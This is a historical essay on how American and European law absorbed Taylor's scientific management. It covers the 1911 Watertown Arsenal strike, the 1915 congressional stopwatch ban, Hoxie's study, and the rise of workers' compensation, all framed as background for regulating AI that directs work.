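# How law absorbed scientific management, and what that history predicts for AI that directs work

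## Scientific management and the legal power to direct work

Scientific management, or Taylorism, is a system for running workplaces that the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1856–1915) developed from the 1880s onward. Managers study each task, set a method and a time for it, and tie pay to meeting both. The central technique is time study, which means timing the parts of a job, usually with a stopwatch, to set how long the whole job should take. Employers in many countries adopted all or part of the system, and American unions came to oppose it bitterly.

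Employers have since found other ways to direct work, including the moving assembly line, computer monitoring, and software that assigns tasks and scores and disciplines workers. Each time, legislators, courts, regulators and unions had to settle how far the employer could go. Nine episodes in the United States and Europe show how they did it, from a 1911 strike over the stopwatch at an American arsenal to the law on workplace AI in California and the European Union in 2026. Now that AI has begun to direct work, there is little evidence besides this history for predicting how the law will respond.

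### Taylor's system, step by step

Taylor joined the machine shop of the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia in 1878 and soon became a gang boss. He was convinced that the machinists were holding output to about a third of a good day's work, and he fought them for about three years with dismissals, wage cuts and fines. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) acknowledged that the piecework system would not let them earn more for working harder, and that he had told friends in the shop he would resist too in their place. He blamed management for not knowing how long a job ought to take, and estimated that the men under him knew ten times as much as he did.

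Taylor's remedy, from 1883, was to time the elements of a job instead of searching old records and guessing. His most detailed description of the procedure is in *Shop Management* (1903). The observer breaks the job into elements, so that moving earth by wheelbarrow, for instance, becomes filling the barrow, lifting the handles, wheeling it full, dumping and turning, returning empty, and dropping the barrow to shovel again. Some elements last only five or six seconds. Taylor defended dividing work this finely by arguing that timing fifty or sixty shovelling elements would be enough to set the time for many thousands of different shovelling jobs, including jobs nobody had yet watched.

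Next, the 1911 book recommends finding ten or fifteen especially skilful workers, timing each of their movements with a stopwatch, discarding the slow and useless movements, and joining the quickest into a single series that becomes the standard for everyone. Taylor preferred to time only "first-class men" working at their best, and to estimate afterwards how far an average man would fall short. He generally favoured timing people openly, but *Shop Management* also describes a watch hidden in the cover of a notebook, for cases where telling the worker would only cause a row.

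Nobody can work at that speed all day, so the observer adds an allowance for rest and unavoidable delay. In the wheelbarrow example, the allowance was about 27 per cent of the time. Taylor estimated that men carrying 92-pound bars of pig iron could spend 43 per cent of the day under load.

The times and allowances determine a task, a fixed amount of work for the day, which management plans at least a day ahead and gives to the worker in writing. Management then uses pay to enforce it. At Midvale in 1884, Taylor applied a "differential rate" to a steel forging that machinists had been turning at four or five a day for 50 cents each. He concluded that they could turn ten. A man who turned ten now got 35 cents each, or $3.50, and a man who turned fewer got 25 cents each, so nine forgings earned him $2.25. The company's cost per forging, counting wages and machine time, fell from $1.17 to 69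 cents. Taylor's associate Henry Gantt devised a milder version that guaranteed the ordinary day's wage and added a bonus for completing the task.

The last step moves planning from the shop to a planning department. "All possible brain work should be removed from the shop," Taylor wrote in *Shop Management*. He split the old foreman's job among eight people. Four worked from the planning room. One set the order of work, one wrote the instruction cards, one kept times and costs, and a "shop disciplinarian" dealt with lateness and disobedience and made sure there was a complete record of each man's "virtues and defects". The other four went around the machines to check that workers followed the cards. One consequence was cheaper labour. In the machine shop at Bethlehem Steel, where Taylor was a consultant from 1898 to 1901, about 95 per cent of the men running the roughing machines under the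 bonus system were former labourers whom the company had trained.

Suppose a worker packs about 90 crates in a ten-hour day and earns $2.00. A time-study man divides the job into four elements and times each one: fetching the crate (30 seconds), filling it (75), nailing the lid (60) and stacking it (15). Each crate therefore takes three minutes. He allows 25 per cent of the day for rest and delay, which leaves 450 working minutes, so he sets the task at 150 crates. The company offers $3.00 a day for meeting it, either as a $1.00 bonus on the old day wage or as a piece rate of 2 cents a crate, which drops to 1.4 cents on every crate if she falls short.

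| Crates packed in the day | Day wage plus bonus | Differential piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2.00 | $1.40 |
| 149 | $2.00 | $2.09 |
| 150 | $3.00 | $3.00 |

Her pay has gone up by half and her output by two thirds, so the labour cost of a crate has fallen from 2.2 cents to 2. These figures depend heavily on the allowance. If the time-study man had allowed 15 per cent instead of 25, the task would have been 170 crates, and the same 150 would have earned her $2.00 or $2.10. Taylor granted that the allowance seems at first to be the hardest part to investigate, but he thought observers could study it about as accurately as the rest. Unions had reason to doubt that, since the time-study man worked for the employer.

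Taylor's own evidence should be treated with caution. In his best-known story, a Bethlehem labourer he called "Schmidt" supposedly went from loading 12½ tons of pig iron a day to 47½ when his pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85. The historian Daniel Nelson, who gives the fullest short account of how the system arose (Nelson 1992, in *A Mental Revolution*), judges the story largely apocryphal. Taylor also described a bicycle-ball factory where 35 women came to do the inspecting that 120 had done. In 1903 he put the gain in accuracy at one third, but by 1911 he put it at two thirds.

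Most employers did not install the whole system. Taylor told a congressional committee in 1912 that scientific management was a "complete mental revolution" and that the stopwatch was only a device. But Nelson found that manufacturers mostly wanted to solve particular problems, and many machine-shop owners brought in time study and incentive pay partly to weaken the machinists' union. So workers fought largely over these practices, and lawmakers heard largely about them.

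### The right to direct work

Scientific management required no change in the law, because a contract of employment already gave the employer the right to direct work, meaning the legal power to give orders about how, when and how fast people do it. The economist Ronald Coase based his explanation of why companies exist on that power. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that a worker agrees, for pay, to obey an employer's directions "within certain limits". The contract states only those limits, which saves the cost of negotiating a separate bargain for every small job. Coase found the same idea in an English textbook on the law of master and servant, which distinguished employees from independent contractors by the employer's right to say when to work, what to do and how to do it. A contract with no limits would amount to slavery, and the textbook's author considered it void.

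Seen this way, Taylor's instruction card is an unusually detailed order. Coase's open-ended contract had always allowed such orders, but before Taylor, employers lacked the knowledge to give them.

Employers can enforce their orders by dismissing workers who refuse them. Employment in the United States is generally at will, which means either side may end the job at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. *Work Law* (Racabi, 2024), a casebook for American law students, treats this as a default rule and contrasts it with "just cause", under which the employer must have a good reason for dismissal. A machinist who refused to let anyone time him could therefore lose his job that day, unless a union contract or a statute protected him. Most European countries now require a reason for dismissal, but refusing a lawful order often counts as one.

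People have long disputed whether workers have really agreed to all this. American courts have tended to reason that the worker's freedom to quit matches the employer's freedom to dismiss. *The powerful role of unproven economic assumptions in work law*, a paper from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, objects that courts rely on this balance without checking it against evidence. The law professors Bogg and Estlund (2024), in the *Comparative Labor Law & Policy Journal*, take a middle position. They accept that large organisations need someone with authority to coordinate work, and that people who take jobs consent to some of it. They deny that this consent extends to arbitrary power. Workers lose something by quitting even when other jobs exist, and the next job usually comes with a boss too. Bogg and Estlund think the law has to provide ways to contest decisions and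 set some fixed limits, in addition to protecting the freedom to leave.

A more radical criticism is that the employer's power is itself a legal choice. Racabi has argued for abolishing the employer's prerogative, "the legal authority to make unilateral decisions in the workplace", according to Private Law Theory's *What If I Told You That Employer Power Is a Legal Construct*. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, highlights joint control by managers, workers and the community as one replacement. Legislatures have seldom come close to such a change, and have generally kept the employer's right to direct work while debating its limits.

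### From the planning office to software

Later technologies took over the planning office's jobs a few at a time. The moving assembly line brings each piece of work to the worker and sets the time for it, which was much of the job of Taylor's route clerk and "speed boss". Computer monitoring does the work of the time clerk, and some of the inspector's, by recording each call, keystroke or scan as it happens. Software that also hands out the next job, rates the result and triggers a warning replaces the instruction card and does the disciplinarian's work. Researchers use the term "algorithmic management" for software, with or without AI, that does managers' tasks such as assigning, monitoring, rating or disciplining.

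The term "algorithmic management" dates from a 2015 study by Lee and colleagues of ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft. The review essay *Algorithmic Management* traces its spread, including a 2020 article by Kellogg and colleagues that sorts what the software does into direction, evaluation and discipline, all of which Taylor would have recognised. The essay also draws on a 2021 review by Wood, which distinguishes systems that call on a human manager to step in, systems that run without one, and systems no manager can override. Wood found that most belonged to the first group, with ride-hailing a rare case of software running largely by itself.

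In *From Taylorism to Algorithmic Management*, a study for the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, Rani and Williams also see algorithmic management as a continuation of scientific management, by way of car plants and call centres. They find that the new element is the quantity of data firms can now collect about each worker. In their cases, from six sectors in seven countries, similar tools led to very different results, depending on which features managers switched on and whether data protection law or collective bargaining limited their use. If that is right, the legal response can change how a technology affects the workers it manages.

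### Absorption and lag

Lawmakers and courts have reached for seven main tools.

- Ban: the employer may not use the method, or may not use it in certain workplaces.
- Liability: the employer pays for the harm the method does.
- Bargaining duty: the employer must negotiate with the union before changing the method.
- Pay and hours rule: the employer must count the time the work takes and pay for it.
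- Health standard: the employer must keep pace and strain within limits that protect workers' bodies.
- Data right: workers can see, correct or challenge the records and scores an employer keeps on them.
- Presumption of status: the company must treat a worker as an employee unless it proves otherwise.

Every tool on the list except the ban is a form of absorption. The law accepts a method of directing work and regulates its terms, costs or procedures. Absorption can be demanding, and a strict health standard may cost an employer more than a narrow ban. The term means that the method stays lawful, however workers fare under it.

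Four dates help to measure how long the law takes to respond: when the method came into wide use, when workers first organised against it, when the first binding rule took effect, and when someone first enforced that rule. Lag is the number of years from the first wide use to the first binding rule. Protest has its own date because it can come early or late. Taylor wrote in 1903 that workers had never struck against him, but by 1910 the machinists' union and the American Federation of Labor both opposed his system, and in 1911 workers at the Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts walked out over it. Enforcement has its own date because a rule can go unused for years.

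The date of wide use is the hardest of the four to establish. Taylor began timing work with a stopwatch in 1883, but only in one shop. In 1911 he wrote of "hundreds" of time-study men at work. Counting from 1883 instead of 1911 adds 28 years to the lag, so the date has to be based on evidence that many employers were using a method rather than on a pioneer's first trial.

The idea that law trails technology has a well-known source in *Social Change* (1922), by the American sociologist William Ogburn. He argued that machines and other material things tend to change first, and that the customs and laws adapted to the old ones catch up later, after a period of maladjustment. He called this delay cultural lag. One of his main examples was injured factory workers, who he thought had needed a new compensation system decades before American states began to pass compensation laws around 1910. The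 legal historian Lawrence Friedman and the sociologist Jack Ladinsky later objected that the older accident law had been serving powerful interests in those decades and was not simply outdated. The delay is equally long on either account, but its length doesn't show whether a rule came late because nobody had thought of it or because somebody was blocking it.

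## The stopwatch ban in US government arsenals, 1911 to 1949

The Watertown Arsenal, a government factory near Boston, made gun carriages for the Army and employed about 600 people. It belonged to the Ordnance Department, which supplied the Army's weapons and was run by General William Crozier, who had got to know Taylor early. A Swedish essay, *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (2020) ("The first strike and its repercussions"), describes why the Army suited Taylor better than the Navy. Taylor thought naval officers took little interest in their yards. Army officers had to deal with industrial problems as much as military ones, and some had already tried his system on their own, with little resistance from the workers.

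Taylor's associate Carl Barth started work at Watertown on 14 June 1909. He spent about two years going over the machinery and organising the plant, and the arsenal offered its first bonus only in May 1911, according to Drury's doctoral study, *Scientific Management* (1915).

During those two years Taylor's system became famous. In November 1910 the lawyer Louis Brandeis, who was fighting an increase in railway freight rates, called witnesses to show that the railways could cut costs through scientific management instead. One claimed that the railways could save a million dollars a day. The next month a board of arsenal commanders recommended Watertown's methods for use elsewhere, and in the spring of 1911 the Army took steps to introduce them at the Rock Island Arsenal in Illinois. The employees there attacked the plan, with help from Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation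 of Labor, and James O'Connell, president of the machinists' union. They also got a hearing in Congress, where the House Committee on Labor took testimony on 28 April (*Testimony on Watertown Arsenal Hearings*, 1911, Taylor's papers, Samuel C. Williams Library). Organised protest began more than three months before anyone at Watertown went on strike.

### The strike and the House inquiry

In August 1911 Barth's assistant Dwight Merrick, a specialist in time study, took his stopwatch into the Watertown foundry. The moulders there packed sand around patterns to form moulds for metal castings, a skilled craft with its own union. On 11 August a moulder named Joseph Cooney refused to let Merrick time him. The arsenal dismissed him, and the other moulders walked out. In a petition to the commanding officer, Colonel Charles Wheeler, they called the stopwatch humiliating and "un-American in principle"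 and asked him to end its use.

The moulders came back within days, and the arsenal kept installing the system. Cooney had no legal protection, since timing him fell within the employer's right to direct work. Crozier suspected that the agitation over Rock Island had set off the walkout.

The moulders had one advantage over workers in a private foundry because Congress paid for the arsenal. On 21 August, ten days after the walkout, the House of Representatives authorised a special committee to investigate. William B. Wilson, a former officer of the mineworkers' union who later became Secretary of Labor, chaired it. The other members were William Redfield, later Secretary of Commerce, and John Tilson. They heard witnesses in Boston, New York and Washington between 4 October 1911 and 12 February 1912, and the testimony fills the three volumes of *The Taylor and other systems of shop management*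 (1912).

Taylor told the committee that unions should regard his system as their best friend, because it did all the good they had tried to do for workers and corrected their one bad practice, holding down output. In 1895 he had praised English unions for shortening hours and improving conditions. But he thought unions were useful only while employers and workers were fighting over how to divide the proceeds, and that his system would end the fight by making the proceeds much larger. According to Drury, Taylor's circle believed that science would settle wages, hours and tasks, leaving unions nothing to bargain over, and that deciding how to run a shop by "counting noses" was ridiculous.

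Wilson's seven-page report (1912) came out on 9 March. It cautiously approved some features of scientific management, condemned others and recommended no legislation. Congress passed the ban three years later, after continued pressure from the unions.

### The Army's figures and the unions' objections

Crozier defended the system by reporting that it had saved Watertown $49,000 in the year to June 1912, and would have saved $100,000 if the arsenal had used it all year as widely as it did in May and June. He had cut the next year's estimates by more than $240,000. The arsenal had also used up $122,000 worth of surplus stores, a one-time gain. Crozier's officers compared job cards for about sixty jobs that workers had done both on ordinary day wages and under the new premium, and found that output per worker was about two and a half times as high under the premium.

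The premium was gentler than the differential piece rate that Taylor had used at Midvale. A time-study man worked out how long a job should take and added two thirds, so a 30-minute job had a 50-minute allowance. A worwho beat the allowance received half a minute's extra pay for each minute saved. A worker who finished in 30 minutes earned 10 minutes' extra pay, a third above the day rate, and one who finished in 40 earned an eighth above it. Workers who took longer than 50 minutes still got their full day wage. In September 1913 Crozier said that the arsenal had dismissed nobody for failing to earn a premium.

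By May 1913 about 210 of the 600 employees were doing some premium work. Those in the machine shop averaged 24 per cent above the day rate while doing it, and fewer than 4 per cent earned no premium. If output rose two and a half times and pay by about a quarter, the wage cost of a job fell by half. These figures come from the department that had chosen the system, and the gains were not all due to the stopwatch, because Barth had overhauled the machines first. Drury also warned that in machine shops generally it was hard to separate the effect of the new management from that of high-speed steel, the better cutting metal that Taylor's experts brought with them.

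Crozier's figures also show that more machinists earned a premium of 30 to 35 per cent than a premium in any other five-point band. Under the arsenal's formula, a worker earned that much only by finishing a job timed at 30 minutes in roughly 29 to 31 minutes. The largest group was therefore working at almost exactly the speed the time-study man had set, even though the two-thirds allowance made the target look generous.

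The unions objected mostly to things other than pay. In 1914, N. P. Alifas, who led the machinists' district for government workers, testified about scientific management before the Commission on Industrial Relations, which Congress had set up in 1912 to find the causes of industrial unrest. He said machinists wanted to work at a comfortable speed, not as fast as they could. The engineers assumed that a worker ought to produce as much as he could without harming himself, and a time study could not prove this to someone who disagreed.

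National union leaders also feared for their organisations, and Taylor told the same commission that members had left their unions in large numbers at Midvale, Bethlehem and, to some extent, every other company where he had worked. Drury's account also suggests that nobody had struck against Taylor's system before 1911 because it had grown up mainly around Philadelphia, where unions were weak. At Bethlehem, not one employee belonged to a union in early 1910. Watertown was one of the first places where the system was introduced among organised craftsmen.

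In June 1913 a majority of the Watertown employees signed a petition against the stopwatch system, and their union representatives filed another four days later. Drury thought the petitions misrepresented how the workers felt. The number of signatures is not enough to tell whether he was right, because about 390 of the 600 employees did no premium work that May, so the majority who signed might not have included anyone who had earned a premium.

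### How the ban worked

The American Federation of Labor condemned scientific management at its 1913 and 1914 conventions, and its allies in Congress introduced several bills against the stopwatch. The measure that passed was an amendment to the Army's annual budget, sponsored by Massachusetts congressman Frederick Deitrick. The House forced it on an unwilling Senate on 3 March 1915, along with a matching clause for the Navy. The Samuel C. Williams Library files the papers on the Army amendment under "Dietrick Amendment".

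The text is a three-part proviso (a condition attached to a grant of money) near the end of the Ordnance Department's section in *An Act Making appropriations for the support of the Army* (1915), which became law on 4 March.

- No money in the act may pay any officer, manager, foreman or other person in charge of a government employee's work while that person makes a time study of the employee's job or movements "with a stop watch or other time-measuring device", or causes someone else to make one.
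- No money in the act may pay an employee any "premium or bonus or cash reward" on top of regular wages, except for suggestions that improve a government plant or save it money.
- The government will allow no claim for services that a person performed while breaking the proviso.

The proviso withheld pay from supervisors who conducted time studies, but it did not make time study an offence or give workers a right to sue. This spared workers the risk that Cooney had taken, since stopping the timing no longer required them to refuse an order. A senior officer could not avoid the penalty by sending a subordinate with the watch, because the proviso covered anyone who caused a study to be made. The clause about claims prevented a supervisor who lost his salary from asking the government to pay for the same hours as services.

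The ban left most of Taylor's system alone. The arsenals could keep the planning department, the instruction cards, the standard tools and the overhauled machines. On a natural reading, clerks could also keep recording when a job started and finished. But the ban on bonuses was wider than the complaint that led to it. It covered any premium, however the arsenal calculated it, and ended the extra pay of everyone on premium work at Watertown.

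The ban expired with each year's appropriation, so Congress had to keep renewing it. On 29 August 1916 it included the ban in both the Navy and the Army appropriations acts. These versions kept the rules on time study and bonuses almost word for word but dropped the clause about claims. The main penalty was still that supervisors could not be paid for time they spent on a study. By the usual account, Congress renewed the ban until 1949, which would mean it lasted 34 years.

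The first rule applied from 1 July 1915, and the War Department began removing the system from the arsenals before then. The ban therefore came four years after 1911, or 32 years after Taylor's first trials in 1883. Taylor died on 21 March 1915, less than three weeks after the ban became law.

### What Hoxie found

Before the ban passed, the Commission on Industrial Relations ordered a study to test the claims of both sides. Robert Hoxie, an economist at the University of Chicago, led it with two advisers, Robert Valentine for the employers' interest in management and John Frey, who edited the moulders' union journal, for labour. They spent more than a year examining 35 shops and consulting firms and interviewing experts and employers. Taylor, Henry Gantt and Harrington Emerson, another consultant, picked almost all of the shops as the best examples of their work, so any faults Hoxie found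 were faults of the system at its best. Hoxie, Valentine and Frey all signed the findings without exceptions. The final report of the Commission on Industrial Relations (1915) summarised the findings that August, five months after Congress passed the ban.

Hoxie's team rejected the claim that time study was a science. They identified seventeen sources of variation in how observers made studies and set tasks, including the observer's judgement and prejudice. Any one of these could greatly change the result. Most of the time-study men earned little more than a good mechanic and had hardly any say in how the shop ran, although the system depended on their fairness. The report concluded that tasks set this way were not objective facts exempt from bargaining.

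Hoxie looked for a scientific method of setting the basic wage and found none. He did find that rates were being cut, and he traced the cuts to the system itself. Employers had good reason to keep a promised rate, because breaking the promise would destroy the incentive. But they also kept improving machines and methods, and each change justified a new time study and a new rate. An honest manager could therefore cut rates without breaking a promise. Accurate time studies would not have settled the dispute over these cuts, because unions held that standards should never change to the workers' disadvantage, while scientific management treated any change that raised efficiency as justified.

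The shops varied just as much in how well they protected workers from exhaustion. Some were admirable, but in others managers deeply suspected workers of trying to cheat the time-study man and based the task on the speed of the fastest worker. Hoxie's team did not want to abolish the method. They reported that workers welcomed better machines, tools and storekeeping, and that time study could be fairer than the usual guesswork if someone with exceptional knowledge and judgement carried it out on routine, repetitive work.

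The study has weaknesses. O'Connell, who had led the campaign against the system, was one of the nine commissioners, and Frey came from the union whose members had struck at Watertown. Hirose (廣瀬), a Japanese scholar of management, notes that critics questioned whether Valentine was a suitable representative of scientific management. Hirose adds that the book Hoxie later published was never the commission's official report, though readers often assume it was. Still, Frey and Valentine had opposite reasons to bias the findings, and the conclusion that time study depended on judgement has held up well. Employers' own surveys in the 1920s, described below, also support it.

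### Private industry keeps the stopwatch

The ban covered only workers whose supervisors were paid from the Army and Navy budgets. Congress could attach almost any condition to its own spending, but it had much less power over private factories. In 1918 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that kept the products of child labour out of interstate trade, holding that factory conditions were a matter for the states. The same court would very likely have struck down a federal stopwatch ban that covered private factories.

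Private employers, meanwhile, continued to adopt scientific management. Taylor's associates had introduced the system in nearly 200 businesses by 1915, although Nelson found that in a third of the factories it caused so much controversy that the consultants never reached time study. After Taylor's death a new generation of consultants took over, many of whom sold little except time study and incentive pay. Emerson had more than 200 clients between 1907 and 1925. Charles Bedaux, a French immigrant who promised to save a company more than he charged, had more than 200 American clients by the mid-1930s, including General Electric and Eastman Kodak. Nelson (1995), in *Industrial Engineering and the Industrial Enterprise, 1890-1940*, reports that by 1928 about 6 per cent of firms with fifty or fewer workers had incentive wage plans, compared with 56 per cent of those with more than 3,500. Not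 all of these plans rested on time study, but large private employers had widely adopted the kind of pay that Congress had banned from the arsenals.

Workers also resisted by holding back output. In 1928 the researcher Stanley Mathewson found them doing this to protect their pay and jobs at General Motors and Westinghouse, just as they did in less modern plants. A survey by a group of large companies that year showed that practice varied widely between firms and that the time-study "expert" was essentially a rate setter with no authority to change methods. Hoxie had described the role in much the same way in 1915.

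The stopwatch ban was early, explicit and long-lived, but it did very little to slow the spread of the stopwatch. The arsenal workers won it because their employer's budget went through Congress every year. Machinists in private shops had the same complaint but no comparable way to press it, so the law left their employers free to use the stopwatch.

### From opposition to cooperation

By the 1920s many union leaders were working with the engineers who followed Taylor. The engineers had made the first approach. In about 1915 their society devoted its annual meeting to "Scientific Management and Labor", and more than a hundred people came to discuss organised labour and wages, according to a bulletin reprinted in the Society for Advancement of Management's *Taylor Bulletin* (2025). Morris Cooke, one of Taylor's closest associates, made overtures to union leaders. Union attacks had exposed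 how little Taylor had thought about labour apart from incentive pay, and employers had learned during the wartime boom that recruitment, training and benefits mattered as much as the stopwatch. The Taylor Society, as the engineers' association became known, took up these subjects and formally endorsed collective bargaining. Its members gave up Taylor's claim that science left nothing to negotiate, which Hoxie's findings had already made hard to defend.

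Unions had their own reasons for offering to help raise output. They lost more than a million members in the early 1920s, as the wartime boom ended and employers pushed to run their plants without unions. Offering help was a way to persuade employers that a union was worth having, and it supported a claim to higher wages. In 1923 the machinists' union, which had led the fight against Taylor, agreed to a plan at the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad for joint committees of workers and managers to improve the repair shops. In Cleveland the women's garment workers' union accepted time studies that it oversaw jointly with the employers.

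Nelson considers the practical importance of the engineers' endorsement unclear, though he thinks it removed a major source of misunderstanding. Only a small group of employers, mostly owner-managers, put the new ideas into practice. Consultants such as Bedaux, who promised faster work, were growing much faster. Bedaux's methods set off a new wave of strikes, and "Be-do" regularly appeared on unions' lists of grievances in the 1930s. Protests in car and tyre plants halted the work of whole industrial engineering departments. The unions' new friendliness toward Taylor's followers did not persuade Congress to lift the arsenal ban, which outlasted the cooperation of the 1920s. In private industry, unions increasingly used time studies of their own as evidence in bargaining over the speed of the assembly line.

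## Accidents and know-how: two doctrines built on managers' control

With the arsenal ban, Congress tried to keep managers from controlling one detail of the work, its timing. In the same years, American judges and state legislators had to settle who should pay when work injured someone, and who owned the skills and inventions that workers developed on the job. In both cases they came to assume that managers controlled the work, which made employers pay for injuries and also strengthened employers' claim to the know-how.

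### The three defences

In 1916 slate fell from the roof of a Virginia coal mine and fatally injured Jim Hurd, a miner who had stooped to help another man move a tie for the coal-car track. Virginia had no workers' compensation law yet, so his family could claim damages only if the mine's owner, Stonega Coke and Coal Company, had been negligent. Even a negligent employer had three defences under the common law, the rules that judges build up from case to case. In *Framing the Issues*, the economic historians Fishback and Kantor (2000) use Hurd's death to show how each defence worked.

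- Assumption of risk: the company could argue that Hurd had known about roof falls when he took the job, and that his wages already included something extra for the danger.
- Fellow servant: if another miner had failed to prop up the roof in time, the family would have to sue that miner instead of the company.
- Contributory negligence: if Hurd had propped the roof badly himself, the company owed nothing, even if it had been careless too.

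Hurd was in an entryway, where the company had to keep the roof safe, so its lawyers feared they would lose. His brother asked for $8,000, and the family settled for $2,500. If the slate had fallen in Hurd's own part of the mine, the company could have blamed him or a colleague, and in such cases it paid at most one or two hundred dollars. Surveys from several states suggest that about half the families of workers killed on the job received a payment from the employer, typically about a year's income.

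Most American courts took the fellow servant rule from a Massachusetts case, *Farwell v. Boston & Worcester Rail Road* (1842). A switchman's carelessness had derailed a train and injured its engineer, Farwell. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw ruled against him. Shaw reasoned that, unless the contract provided otherwise, a worker accepted the ordinary risks of the job, his pay presumably reflected them, and he could prevent accidents better than the employer could. But Farwell had no control over the switchman and had probably never met him.

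Shaw's last reason depended on who controlled the work, and judges kept returning to it. The legal historian John Fabian Witt, in *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910* (1998), found that they rejected claims because they did not expect employers to supervise every detail of a job. The judges were partly right about skilled workers. Crews in iron-rolling mills, for example, agreed a price per ton with the owner, then divided the work and pay among themselves. The few judges who rejected the fellow servant rule believed that employers had more control. In 1860 Wisconsin's supreme court held that a company that controlled its workers should pay when one injured another, and that having to pay would make the company control them better, but the court soon overruled itself.

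### From fault to a fixed payment

After the Civil War, managers took closer control of work in more industries, and judges began making exceptions to the fellow servant rule. In some states, an injured worker could recover damages from the employer if the careless coworker was a superior standing in for the employer or belonged to a different department. By 1906, seven state legislatures had abolished the rule and eighteen others had changed it for railways.

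Workers' compensation went further by dropping the question of fault. If Hurd had died in Virginia in 1919, his family would have had to show little more than that the accident happened while he was working. They would have received $100 for the funeral and half his weekly earnings, up to $10 a week, for 300 weeks. The total would have been at most $3,100 over nearly six years, not much more than the $2,500 they actually got. The new system did far more for families whose claims the old defences would have blocked. States also put prices on injuries. In New York's 1916 figures, the loss of both feet was worth $6,083.61 and the loss of a big toe $407.67.

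New York passed the first modern American compensation law in 1910. It covered certain dangerous trades and let injured workers choose between the fixed payment and a lawsuit in which the employer could no longer use the old defences. In *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway* (1911) the state's highest court struck it down, ruling that making a blameless employer pay took his property without due process of law. New York amended its constitution and passed a revised law in 1913. *The Burdens of All* (Ranney, 2021) notes that courts in Massachusetts, Washington and Wisconsin upheld their states' laws soon after *Ives*, and by the end of the decade 39 states had compensation laws.

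The US Supreme Court settled the federal question in *New York Central Railroad v. White* (1917), a case about the death of a night watchman. The railway objected to paying when it had not been at fault. The justices answered that both sides had gained and lost under the law, and that neither had a right to keep the old common-law rules. The employer lost its defences but no longer faced a claim for full damages, while the worker gave up that claim for a smaller payment that was nearly certain. Lawyers sometimes call this exchange the Grand Bargain, and Spieler (2016), in *(Re)assessing the Grand Bargain*, stresses that it protects employers from any further liability for the injury.

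### Control as a reason to pay

The exchange doesn't explain why legislators came to think it fair to charge employers for accidents that nobody had carelessly caused. *Speedy Fred Taylor and the Ironies of Enterprise Liability* (Witt, 2003) traces the idea to Taylor and other engineers who reorganised factory management from the 1880s. They tried to persuade workers and the public that managers were properly responsible for even the smallest details of production. In the same period, some large firms set up accident benefit funds for employees, and engineers began to treat accidents as preventable through better-organised work.

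If managers decide how people do a job, they are also best able to make it safe. Witt calls the resulting theory enterprise liability, which holds that a business should pay for the injuries it causes because it can best prevent them and can spread the cost. He thinks the engineers had no idea how far the theory would go. After 1960, American judges greatly expanded liability for defective products and medical mistakes, and the managers who had inherited Taylor's methods bitterly opposed the change.

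The arguments for compensation support him. When a New York commission took evidence in 1909, a vice president of the New York Edison Company wrote that employers should bear the expense of injuries as a manufacturing cost. The carpenters' union compared the injured worker to "the damaged machine" and wanted employers to pay for both out of profits. Samuel Gompers told the commission that work was becoming so specialised that the worker was turning into part of the machine. To win compensation, the unions described work much as Taylor wanted it to be, though Gompers's federation condemned scientific management at its conventions a few years later.

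Compensation in turn gave managers a reason to tighten control. Once injuries cost more, companies wrote detailed safety rules for particular jobs and told workers what to wear. In 1910 Louis Brandeis, whose railway case made Taylor famous, proposed a way to share that control. Injured workers would be paid automatically, while a jury of workmen would hear evidence in public and decide who was to blame. Witt found little sign of support for the plan. Employers had no obvious reason to let their own workers judge them, and unions did not want workers to pay into an insurance fund, as such plans required.

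### Other explanations

Scientific management had reached few workplaces when these laws passed, and Witt accepts that the ambition to control work spread much further than the practice. Europe is a harder problem for his argument, because Germany set up compulsory accident insurance in 1884 and Britain made many employers compensate injured workers regardless of fault in 1897, before Taylor had published either of his main books. This kind of law therefore did not require Taylor's ideas, although a more general belief that managers ran the factory may have mattered in all three countries.

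Since the 1960s many historians have argued instead that employers wanted predictable accident costs. Witt objects that employers could already buy insurance, and that insurers in New York raised their rates after the 1910 law, one of them by 50 per cent. Uncertainty also favoured large companies, which could afford to lose a lawsuit when an injured worker usually couldn't.

Fishback and Kantor have a good explanation of why employers would support a law that cost them more. They estimate that average payments to accident victims' households rose by 75 to 200 per cent. But in the dangerous industries they studied, the real wages of non-union workers fell, so those workers paid for much of the increase themselves. Union members in coal mining and the building trades gave up much less. Employers got more certainty and fewer quarrels with their workforce. Workers gained insurance that private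 companies had been reluctant to sell them, because an insurer could not easily tell who had the riskiest job. Kantor and Fishback's *How Minnesota Adopted Workers' Compensation* adds that many employers in the state had come to support workers' compensation by 1910, after new liability laws and court decisions pushed up their insurance premiums.

This evidence is better than Witt's on who supported the laws and why they passed when they did. It relies on the assumption that employers and workers could foresee roughly how the laws would affect them, which is easier to believe of employers, who had insurance quotations. Witt is more convincing on why fixed payments without fault came to seem fair.

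After workers' compensation arrived, accident rates fell in manufacturing and rose in coal mining. Fishback and Kantor suggest that better-insured workers may have taken less care. The difference also gives Witt's account a little support, since factory managers could enforce safety rules on people they watched all day, while miners had traditionally worked with little supervision.

### What "lag" leaves out

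Accident law was one of Ogburn's main examples of cultural lag, but it seems to fit the idea less well than the dates suggest. The National Labor Union, a federation of American unions, demanded reform of employers' liability in 1868, and New York passed its compensation law 42 years later. The unions of 1868, however, had not asked for compensation. They wanted to abolish the employer's defences and keep the lawsuit, so that a jury could publicly blame the employer. They distrusted payment without fault because it resembled the benefit funds that companies had used to draw workers away from unions. Most unions supported it only from about 1909, after years in which their own bills died in committee or came out full of exceptions.

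Lawrence Friedman and Jack Ladinsky examined this history in *Social Change and the Law of Industrial Accidents* (1967) to test whether "lag" was a meaningful idea. They explained the fellow servant rule as a way of sparing young industries the cost of accidents. Injured workers kept suing, judges and legislators weakened the rule, and by the end of the century employers were paying heavily for a system that protected them badly and still left most victims with little. Workers' compensation became possible when enough workers and employers preferred it to the existing system. On this view, much of the delay was bargaining between groups that wanted different things, and calling it a lag wrongly assumes that there was a better rule everyone should have recognised.

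Their account of where the rule came from is less secure. Witt objects that nobody can derive a particular legal rule from the general needs of a growing economy. He thinks nineteenth-century beliefs about workers' independence also shaped the law. The point about lag doesn't depend on this dispute, and it affects the measure used for all nine episodes. The lag is still worth measuring, but in accident law it covers a long fight over what the rule should be.

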